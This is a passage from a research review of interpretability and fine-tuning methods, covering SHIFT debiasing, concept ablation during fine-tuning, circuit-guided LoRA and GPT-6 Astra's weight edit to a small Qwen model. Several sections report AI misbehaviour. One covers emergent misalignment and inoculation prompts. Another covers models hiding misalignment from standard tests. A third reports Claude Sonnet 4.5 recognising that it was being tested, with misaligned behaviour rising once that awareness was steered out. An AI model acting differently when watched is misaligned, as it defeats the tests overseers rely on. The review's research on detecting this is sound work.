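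If balanced labels were available, ordinary training would probably work better than SHIFT. The oracle, a simple linear classifier trained on such labels, matched retrained SHIFT on average and slightly beat it on the worst group, without an SAE or anyone to read its features. A more flexible method such as LoReFT could also use the labels, and might widen the lead. On AxBench, where labels were available, learned directions clearly beat SAE features.

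### Deleting gendered words

SHIFT's success looks less impressive because a simpler method did slightly better. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a forum post that uses this dataset of biographies, describes deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data and then training an ordinary linear classifier on Pythia's activations. The classifier's accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

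The comparison is not quite equal because the word-deletion classifier used layer 1, while SHIFT's used layer 4. At layer 4, deleting words gave only 86.5%, perhaps because later layers encode gender from remaining clues, such as first names. If the author chose layer 1 using balanced data, word deletion benefited from information that SHIFT did not have. Still, the result shows that deleting a short list of words can remove most of the bias.

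SHIFT itself may have worked in much the same way. Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues switched off in Pythia came from the embedding, the model's first vector for each token, before any layer has added context. According to the forum post, switching off only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group, without retraining. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The later-layer features therefore helped, but less than the ten features for individual words. Marks and colleagues had no embedding SAE for Gemma, so SHIFT must have succeeded there through other features, though these too may mostly track gendered words.

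Karvonen and colleagues also found that SHIFT didn't need features from throughout the model. With the original kind of SAE, they reached 88% accuracy using features from the embedding and every layer up to layer 4. With a newer kind, they reached 90% using one SAE at a single layer. The experiment therefore supports using separable features more than it supports using a circuit.

A harder test would involve a cue that no short list of words can capture. Karvonen and colleagues moved toward such a test with product reviews in which the type of product coincided with whether the review was positive. They could separate these two with SAE features as well, but they did not try deleting words that express approval or disapproval.

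Later work has mostly used SHIFT to compare SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025) turned it into a benchmark that selects features by their effect on a trained classifier instead of by human judgement. *Aligned Training* (2026) used that benchmark to evaluate a new SAE training method. In the automated version that Karvonen and colleagues introduced, the classifier used for selection learns from labels for the unwanted cue. This is a reasonable test of whether an SAE stores two concepts separately, but it relies on labels that SHIFT was designed to do without.

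### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT corrects a classifier after training, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), developed by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, removes an unwanted concept during training. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the project, which members of the company's interpretability team supervised. The goal was to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appears in every training example, without changing the data. This could be useful if, for example, an advanced model might notice hints that it is in a training environment and developers can't remove them all.

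CAFT ablates the subspace of activations that corresponds to the unwanted concept. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span this subspace, removing it means replacing each activation $h$ with

$$h' = (I - UU^{\top})\,h.$$

If $g'$ is the gradient of the loss at $h'$, the gradient that reaches $h$ is $(I - UU^{\top})g'$. Earlier layers therefore get no training signal to write more of the concept at that site, and later layers can't learn to read it from there. Casademunt and Juang also tried removing only the gradient along these directions, but dropped the idea. This leaves the concept in the activations, where later layers can still learn to use it.

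The method's protection depends on choosing the right subspace. If the model also represents the concept along other directions or can reconstruct it in a later layer, it may still learn to use the concept during training. A subspace that overlaps with the intended skill could prevent the model from learning that skill.

One use of CAFT is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. As in the problem of the professors and nurses, the training examples fit both a model that has learned only to write insecure code and one that has become malicious in general.

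Inoculation prompting addresses the same problem by changing the training prompts instead of the activations. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) adds the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data. It reports that, in all three settings tested, the fine-tuned models were much less misaligned when the instruction was absent and still learned the narrow behaviour. A separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), lists CAFT among earlier methods for controlling what a model learns from fine-tuning and argues that changing only the prompts is simpler.

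Adding an instruction changes the training data, which CAFT's original task ruled out. But it requires no SAE and no labels that separate narrow from general misbehaviour. A person only has to name the unwanted trait. CAFT also needs someone who can recognise the trait, in order to choose the subspace, so the instruction is a serious competitor.

The inoculation prompt doesn't always remove the misbehaviour completely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models could pass standard tests and still behave badly when a test prompt contained certain cues, although inoculation still reduced the rate of bad behaviour in those cases. A comparison with CAFT should include such cues, because removing a concept during training could leave similar gaps.

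### Google DeepMind's results with SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had expected SAEs to help with misleading cues in another way. A classifier that depends on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, so it should work better on new kinds of data. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing this idea by training classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations to detect harmful requests, then evaluating them on requests from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

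An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new data, and the best single SAE feature did worse. Classifiers that combined five or more features were close to perfect on familiar data but generalized less well than the probe, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations helped, but not enough to match the probe.

The features helped the team discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting in ways a classifier could exploit, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the main comparison, which may also have kept the ordinary probe from learning them. But SAEs may not be necessary for finding such cues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods revealed misleading cues about as well. They also noted that the few positive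 results for SAEs on practical tasks, including SHIFT's, each came from a single example, and that the baselines varied in quality.

Marks, lead author of the SHIFT paper, objected that the experiment with harmful requests didn't test SHIFT's method. The classifiers used only a few features, but unlike in SHIFT, nobody had inspected them and excluded the ones that shouldn't matter. The team also had labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. The result is therefore evidence that SAE features are poor detectors when labels exist, but it doesn't show that they fail to help when labels are missing.

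Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They accepted that one disappointing experiment would not have justified this, but they also considered other poor results on steering, unlearning and detection, and known defects of SAEs, such as missing features. In December 2025, the team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest methods first, including prompting.

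Google DeepMind illustrates the approach with Anthropic's work on an unwanted cue that was hard to remove from the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

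The researchers lacked ideal data because it is hard to write realistic tests that a model can't recognise, but they could still write two prompts that differed in the right way. Subtracting the vector could also have made the model behave worse for unrelated reasons, although Google DeepMind doubts this. If the vector worked as intended, the case shows that a simple method may need little labelled data.

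### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, proposed a way to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that SAEs do badly when researchers already know which concept they want to act on, as in detecting harmful requests or steering a model towards baseball, but do better when researchers are trying to find the concept.

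For example, researchers might want to know what makes people click on a news headline. They can train an SAE on representations of the headlines, select the features that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe each one. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly.

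They give two reasons for the difference. First, an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a classifier that uses its features has less information than one that uses the original activations. Second, a feature's errors matter less in discovery. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protest attract clicks, they can check this by labelling the headlines themselves. But if they use the feature to steer or classify, its errors directly affect the result.

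This explains much of the evidence, though Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs always fail on known concepts. They cite Arad and colleagues' improved steering results as a promising exception. SHIFT is harder to classify because it can both reveal an unwanted cue and remove it. Word deletion requires knowing the cue beforehand, whereas a person using SHIFT might notice the gender features without having suspected a problem. Marks and colleagues had built their dataset around gender, so they didn't test this directly.

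Marks thinks that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He sees more value in acting on a concept that people already know about but can't isolate with data. He found it most impressive that, in the biographies experiment, SHIFT could remove gender without labelled examples of it. The success of word deletion makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, but he doesn't think it refutes the basic argument.

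Another participant in the discussion doubted that such problems would arise often, because researchers could put the effort they spend on interpretability into creating better data. This is clearly true for gender, since anyone can write pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she" and compute a difference-in-means vector from them. Subtracting or ablating that vector would be a natural baseline to compare with SHIFT, but Marks and colleagues did not include it.

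### Is the person's judgement a label?

SHIFT needs no new labels on the biographies, but it does need a person to label features. For Pythia, a person judged whether each of 67 features was relevant to profession. These judgments separated profession from the unwanted cue, which the training data did not do.

Labeling features still has some advantages over labeling examples. The person had only a few dozen features to judge, and could judge each one from ordinary web text, without seeing any biographies of male nurses. A language model can also do the judging. Karvonen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how strongly each feature was related to gender or to a profession, and SHIFT worked with these ratings even though they agreed only moderately with human ones. After the researchers adjusted the instructions, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where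 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a score of 0.44 would mean that they agreed 72% of the time.

A person can find the unwanted cue by judging features only if the SAE has features for it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features in artificial data, although they reconstructed the data fairly well. If an SAE spreads a cue over many features that look unrelated, or leaves it in the reconstruction error, a person can't find the cue and switch it off.

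Word deletion gives a learning method human help similar to what SHIFT receives. On the biographies, this approach did about as well as SHIFT, at least when each method used its own layer. This result counts against the claim that interpretability has an advantage when no labels single out the unwanted cue.

The claim is more plausible where people can describe the unwanted cue but can't produce examples without it. Marks describes a model that might tell people either what it believes to be true or what it expects them to believe. On school science questions, researchers can tell which it is doing by asking about common mistakes. On questions whose answers nobody can check, they don't know which examples to label as honest, and there are no particular words to delete. SHIFT could help there if the model had separate, recognisable features for its own beliefs and for the user's. The forum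 post on word deletion proposes a more accessible test. Researchers would look for features that make a reward model (a model that scores replies during training) favour sycophantic answers, then check whether switching them off works better than linear probes or deleting words.

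## Using circuits to decide what to train

Pinpoint tuning uses path patching to select a small share of a model's attention heads, then changes them by gradient descent. Circuit analysis could similarly guide LoRA, where someone has to decide how much each layer can learn by choosing its rank. For a weight matrix of size $d\times k$, LoRA at rank $r$ trains $r(d+k)$ numbers. The rank is usually the same in every layer, although some layers may need to learn more than others.

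Three recent methods examine the model's internals to choose LoRA ranks or the layers to train. If one of them beats ordinary LoRA, the analysis may have found the right layers, or uneven ranks may work better regardless of which layers get the high ones. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by randomly shuffling the same ranks among the layers and retraining.

### CircuitLoRA

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, first studied how fine-tuning affects a circuit. They trained Pythia-1.4B and two larger open models on five kinds of arithmetic problem that the models initially did badly on, such as addition and lowest common multiples. To find each circuit, they scored the model's connections with the path-averaged version of attribution patching, which compared each problem with an altered one, such as the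 same problem with a minus in place of a plus. They kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit.

Fine-tuning mostly kept the same components in the circuit but changed the connections between them. In the three tasks compared, connections changed two to three times as fast as components. CircuitLoRA therefore compares the circuits before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run, finds the layers whose connections changed most, and trains again from the start with a higher rank in those layers. Across the five tasks, it beat standard LoRA by an average of 2.46% with a similar number of parameters.

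A fair comparison with standard LoRA uses the same number of trainable parameters. Suppose a 24-layer model has LoRA adapters of rank 32 in five layers and rank 8 in the other 19. The ranks add up to 312, so the fair comparison is LoRA with rank 13 in every layer. LoRA with rank 8 in every layer would have about 40% fewer parameters.

The changed connections were concentrated in the middle layers, so a good control, in addition to random layers, would be to give the middle layers a higher rank without analysing any circuit. If that worked equally well, the circuit analysis would have added nothing beyond the simple rule of favouring middle layers. The team also used the same fifth of each dataset to find circuits and to measure accuracy, which may have slightly favoured the chosen layers.

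CircuitLoRA needs a complete ordinary fine-tuning run before its own, so it saves parameters but not training time. Reusing circuits might reduce the extra training. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, the combined circuits for the separate steps approximated the circuit for the whole problem. Training only the layers that write sign errors, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, would avoid the first run but would need the same random control.

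How much the circuit analysis contributes here is also debatable. Gradient descent determines which connections change in the first run, and the circuit comparison only measures where those changes occurred. Yin and colleagues use training to select the attention heads, without any circuit. An equivalent test for CircuitLoRA would be to rank layers by how much their weights changed in the first run.

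### Choosing ranks before training

Zhang, Liu and Cheng (2026), in *IFCLoRA*, released in July 2026, set the ranks without a first fine-tuning run. They switch off each attention matrix $i$ in turn on a small set of examples, and record how far the output $H_j$ of each of the next 15 matrices moves:

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = \lVert H_j^{(i\ \text{off})} - H_j\rVert.$$

These numbers form a network of influences. For each matrix, Zhang and colleagues calculate how strongly influence from the model's input reaches it ($a_i$) and how strongly its own influence reaches the output ($b_i$). They rescale the product $a_i b_i$ to get a score $f_i$, and combine it with the gradient-based sensitivity $g_i$ of the loss:

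$$I_i = f_i^{\,1-\rho}\,g_i^{\,\rho}.$$

Matrices with higher scores get higher ranks, but the total rank is fixed. The table compares results at an average rank of 8 on school mathematics (GSM8K) and writing short programs (HumanEval).

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | Llama-2-7B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 67.8% | 42.9% | 42.1% | 15.0% |
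| LoRA+ (equal ranks, two learning rates) | 71.3% | 44.9% | 52.0% | 18.5% |
| AdaLoRA (adjusts ranks during training) | 70.6% | 41.9% | 50.7% | 17.7% |
| GoRA (sets ranks from gradients) | 72.2% | 48.4% | 54.2% | 24.6% |
| IFCLoRA | 72.5% | 49.0% | 55.6% | 24.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 73.7% | 51.4% | 59.2% | 35.2% |

IFCLoRA beats LoRA by 4.7 to 13.5 points on mathematics, but little of this gain seems to depend on tracing influence. GoRA, which uses only gradients, comes within 1.5 points of IFCLoRA in every column. Its deficit is clearly larger than the variation between training runs only on mathematics in Llama-2-7B. Even LoRA+, which keeps all ranks equal, achieves about three quarters of IFCLoRA's gain on mathematics in both models, so ordinary LoRA was a weak baseline for reasons that have little to do with rank.

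IFCLoRA also changes where training starts. LoRA normally starts from random directions, whereas IFCLoRA starts from the directions in which activations moved when the team switched off earlier matrices. Separating the effect of the ranks from the effect of the starting directions would take one run with the traced ranks and an ordinary start, and another with shuffled ranks and the traced start. The network of influences is also looser than a circuit, because $\Delta_{i\to j}$ counts any change in activations, whether or not it affects the answer. Only the gradient term depends on the right answers.

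### Training a third of the layers

In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (October 2026), Zuo, Huang and Wang train only some layers. They use path patching to study models already trained with LoRA, but they choose which layers to train with a cruder test on the model before LoRA training. They zero each layer's attention output and MLP output separately, and add up how much each change moves the probability of the model's top prediction. With 30 examples, this takes about a minute or less on one GPU.

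In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they trained the 8 highest-scoring of 28 layers. The second column of the table shows the number of trained layers times the rank, a product proportional to the number of parameters.

| Method | Layers × rank | Commonsense questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, all layers | 28 × 8 = 224 | 53.1% | 37.5% |
| LoRA, all layers | 28 × 16 = 448 | 56.9% | 41.1% |
| LoRA, all layers | 28 × 32 = 896 | 60.4% | 45.5% |
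| LoRA, selected layers | 8 × 16 = 128 | 59.1% | 43.3% |
| LoRA, selected layers | 8 × 32 = 256 | 62.2% | 47.8% |

With roughly equal numbers of parameters, training the selected layers at rank 32 beats training every layer at rank 8 by about 9 points on commonsense questions. Overfitting is unlikely to fully explain why training fewer layers did better, since raising the rank also adds parameters but improved every result. However, the comparison changes both how concentrated the parameters are and which layers they are in. Training eight random layers at rank 32 would show how much the choice of layers matters.

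Zuo and colleagues did compare their choice with random layers, but on a different test, which measured how well a 36-layer model predicted Chinese instruction data. When 12 layers were trained, the selected layers worked best, with a perplexity of about 12.3, compared with 14 for the first 12 layers and 16.4 for random ones. However, training all 36 layers worked much better, bringing perplexity down to 5.75, so this test can't explain why training fewer layers did better on the reasoning questions.

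The advantage over all-layer LoRA also shrank in larger models. In the main results, the two methods tied at 82.5% in Qwen3-8B, while in Qwen3-32B the selected layers scored 87.1% and all-layer LoRA scored 87.3%. Those results came from one training run each, and averages over three runs slightly favoured the selected layers. In large models, the main benefit of training only the selected layers is reaching about the same accuracy with fewer trained parameters.

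Zeroing a layer measures how much the model already relies on it, which may not match how much the model would gain from training that layer. In the team's analysis of a 24-layer model, the first three layers ranked among the top seven for all four datasets. Any two datasets shared about four of their top seven layers on average, compared with about two by chance. Part of the ranking therefore reflects layers that the model needs whatever the dataset.

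### How GPT-6 Astra edited a small model

The three LoRA methods use analysis to choose where to train and gradient descent to learn the weight changes. Analysis played a larger part in the edit that GPT-6 Astra made to Qwen3.5-0.8B, mentioned earlier. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked Astra to improve the small model's mathematics without gradients. The small model can reason at length before it answers, but on 93% of its attempts at MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

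Takehi and colleagues presented this as evidence that language models can read and write the weights of neural networks directly. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that this experiment differed from those in which Astra read raw numbers. Here Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. That makes the edit a better example of ordinary interpretability research, in which the researcher observes a failure, finds a direction for it and intervenes.

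The edit changed the output weights of 64 MLP neurons in layer 15 and another 64 in layer 19. If the columns of $W_J$ are those weights and $u$ is the direction for looping, scaled to length one, the new weights are

$$W'_J = W_J - 6\,u\,(u^{\top}W_J).$$

Let $x$ be the activations of the 64 neurons. They used to add $W_Jx$ to the residual stream, and now they add

$$W'_Jx = W_Jx - 6\,(s\cdot x)\,u, \qquad s = W_J^{\top}u.$$

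The quantity $s\cdot x$ is how much the neurons were already writing along $u$. Subtracting it more than once reverses that contribution, as in Agarwal and colleagues' edit for sign errors. At a strength of 6, the reversed contribution is five times as large as the original.

This is why Wang, Hsu and colleagues could treat the weight edit as steering. More generally, such an edit adds

$$(w\cdot x)\,u,$$

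where $x$ stands for the current activations and $w$, which they call a sensing vector, determines how hard to push. Astra's edit amounts to $w=-6s$, which comes straight from the existing weights. This is the part that Wang, Hsu and colleagues improved by training.

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports that the chosen neurons write 40% to 56% more along $u$ when the model is looping than when it goes on to finish. Astra's rule therefore pushes harder during loops, but it also pushes quite hard during useful reasoning. A trained $w$ could improve the strength of the push by giving more weight to the neurons whose activity best distinguishes the two.

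### How good was Astra's direction?

*Steering Out of the Loop* (Yang, Wang and Bai, 2026) compared Astra's edit with several alternatives on the same problems. One used the same formula with a difference-in-means direction, computed from looping and productive parts of the small model's own answers. Others left the weights alone and changed only how the model generates text.

| Change to Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
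|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 13.7% |
| Astra's formula with a difference-in-means direction | 27.4% | 45.9% |
| Make the token that ends the reasoning more likely | 39.6% | 58.2% |
| Switch off the long reasoning | 48.6% | 58.1% |
| Astra's edit | 51.7% | 67.6% |

Astra's direction did much better than the direction from the model's own answers. Wang, Hsu and colleagues also found an advantage for synthetic texts. Real loops may differ from useful reasoning in many ways besides repetition, and an average would pick up those differences too. But the comparison doesn't isolate the direction completely, because Yang, Wang and Bai chose the 64 neurons that wrote most along their own direction.

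The edit mostly lets the model finish problems that it could already solve. Changing a setting that is available to anyone recovered 93% of the gain on MATH-500. Yang, Wang and Bai also gave the unedited model 32 attempts at each problem on which it had always looped, using eight ways of generating text that reduce looping. It solved problems that accounted for 97.7% of the edited model's correct answers on MATH-500 and 99.3% on GSM8K.

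The same team made a direct comparison with fine-tuning. The table covers only problems on which the unedited model always looped and counts only finished answers.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 43.8% | 57.2% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuned on its own correct answers | 37.4–40.6% | 54.6–57.2% | 24.7–28.9% |
| Fine-tuned on a 9-billion-parameter model's answers | 46.8–48.1% | 66.5–67.3% | 39.5–40.2% |

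Astra's edit did at least as well as fine-tuning the model on its own answers, and much better on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers beat the edit on two of the three tests. This is one of the few cases in which an edit based on analysis beats a learned one, and the result depends on the examples used for fine-tuning.

### Other places to stop the loops

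Astra chose layers 15 and 19, but stopping the loops doesn't require editing those layers. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) gave the same task to Claude Opus 5.5, which made its changes at the model's output. Claude rescaled the final activations, which makes the choice of each token more random, and altered the scores of "Wait" and of the token that ends the reasoning. In three attempts with different numbers of practice runs, accuracy on MATH-500 reached 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1%. Rescaling alone gave only 20.9% to 22.1%. Different teams have measured accuracy with Astra's edit at 48.1% to 55.7%, so these results don't establish that the output is a better place to edit.

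Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients and compared this with training random weights, a control that the LoRA studies need. He trained on the small model's own correct answers and tested with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The unedited model scored 15.4%. Training 1,398 selected weights raised this to 42.9%, while training 1,398 random weights gave 16.3%. The choice of weights mattered much less when he trained 139,750 of them, with selected weights giving 45.5% and random ones 43.4%.

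Astra's edit changed 131,072 weights, but all the changes follow from one direction of 1,024 numbers in each layer, a fixed strength and a choice of neurons. Its flexibility is therefore closer to that of Syed's small edit than the weight count suggests, so the choice of neurons may well have mattered. Applying the same formula to 64 random neurons in each of those layers would test this.

Analysis also helped explain what training had found. Most of the 1,398 weights were attached to four channels in the first three layers whose activations hardly vary. This model has no bias terms, the constants that many networks add at each layer, but changing the weights attached to a nearly constant channel has almost the same effect as adding one. When Syed trained only those four channels, replacing the result with three fixed steering vectors gave similar accuracy. Gradient descent had therefore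 found an ordinary steering vector, while Astra's analysis had led to one whose strength depends on the input.

With 4,096 tokens, the trained 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% and Astra's edit scored 6.7%, but with 32,768 tokens Astra's led by 52.1% to 45.7%. At the larger budget, the trained edit finished more of its answers (87.6% against 67.8%), but a smaller share of those were right (52.2% against 76.8%). Its training data may explain both differences. The examples were short solutions that the model had written with its long reasoning switched off, so training rewarded stopping early as well as not looping, whereas Astra's synthetic pairs isolated repetition.

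Combining the two edits worked better than using either alone. Syed added the 139,750-weight version of his edit to Astra's at half strength, and accuracy reached 62.2% with about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. He picked the best of three strengths on the test problems, which slightly inflates the result, but quarter strength still gave 59.8%. The improvement needed both edits, since the trained edit at half strength scored only 46.7% on its own.
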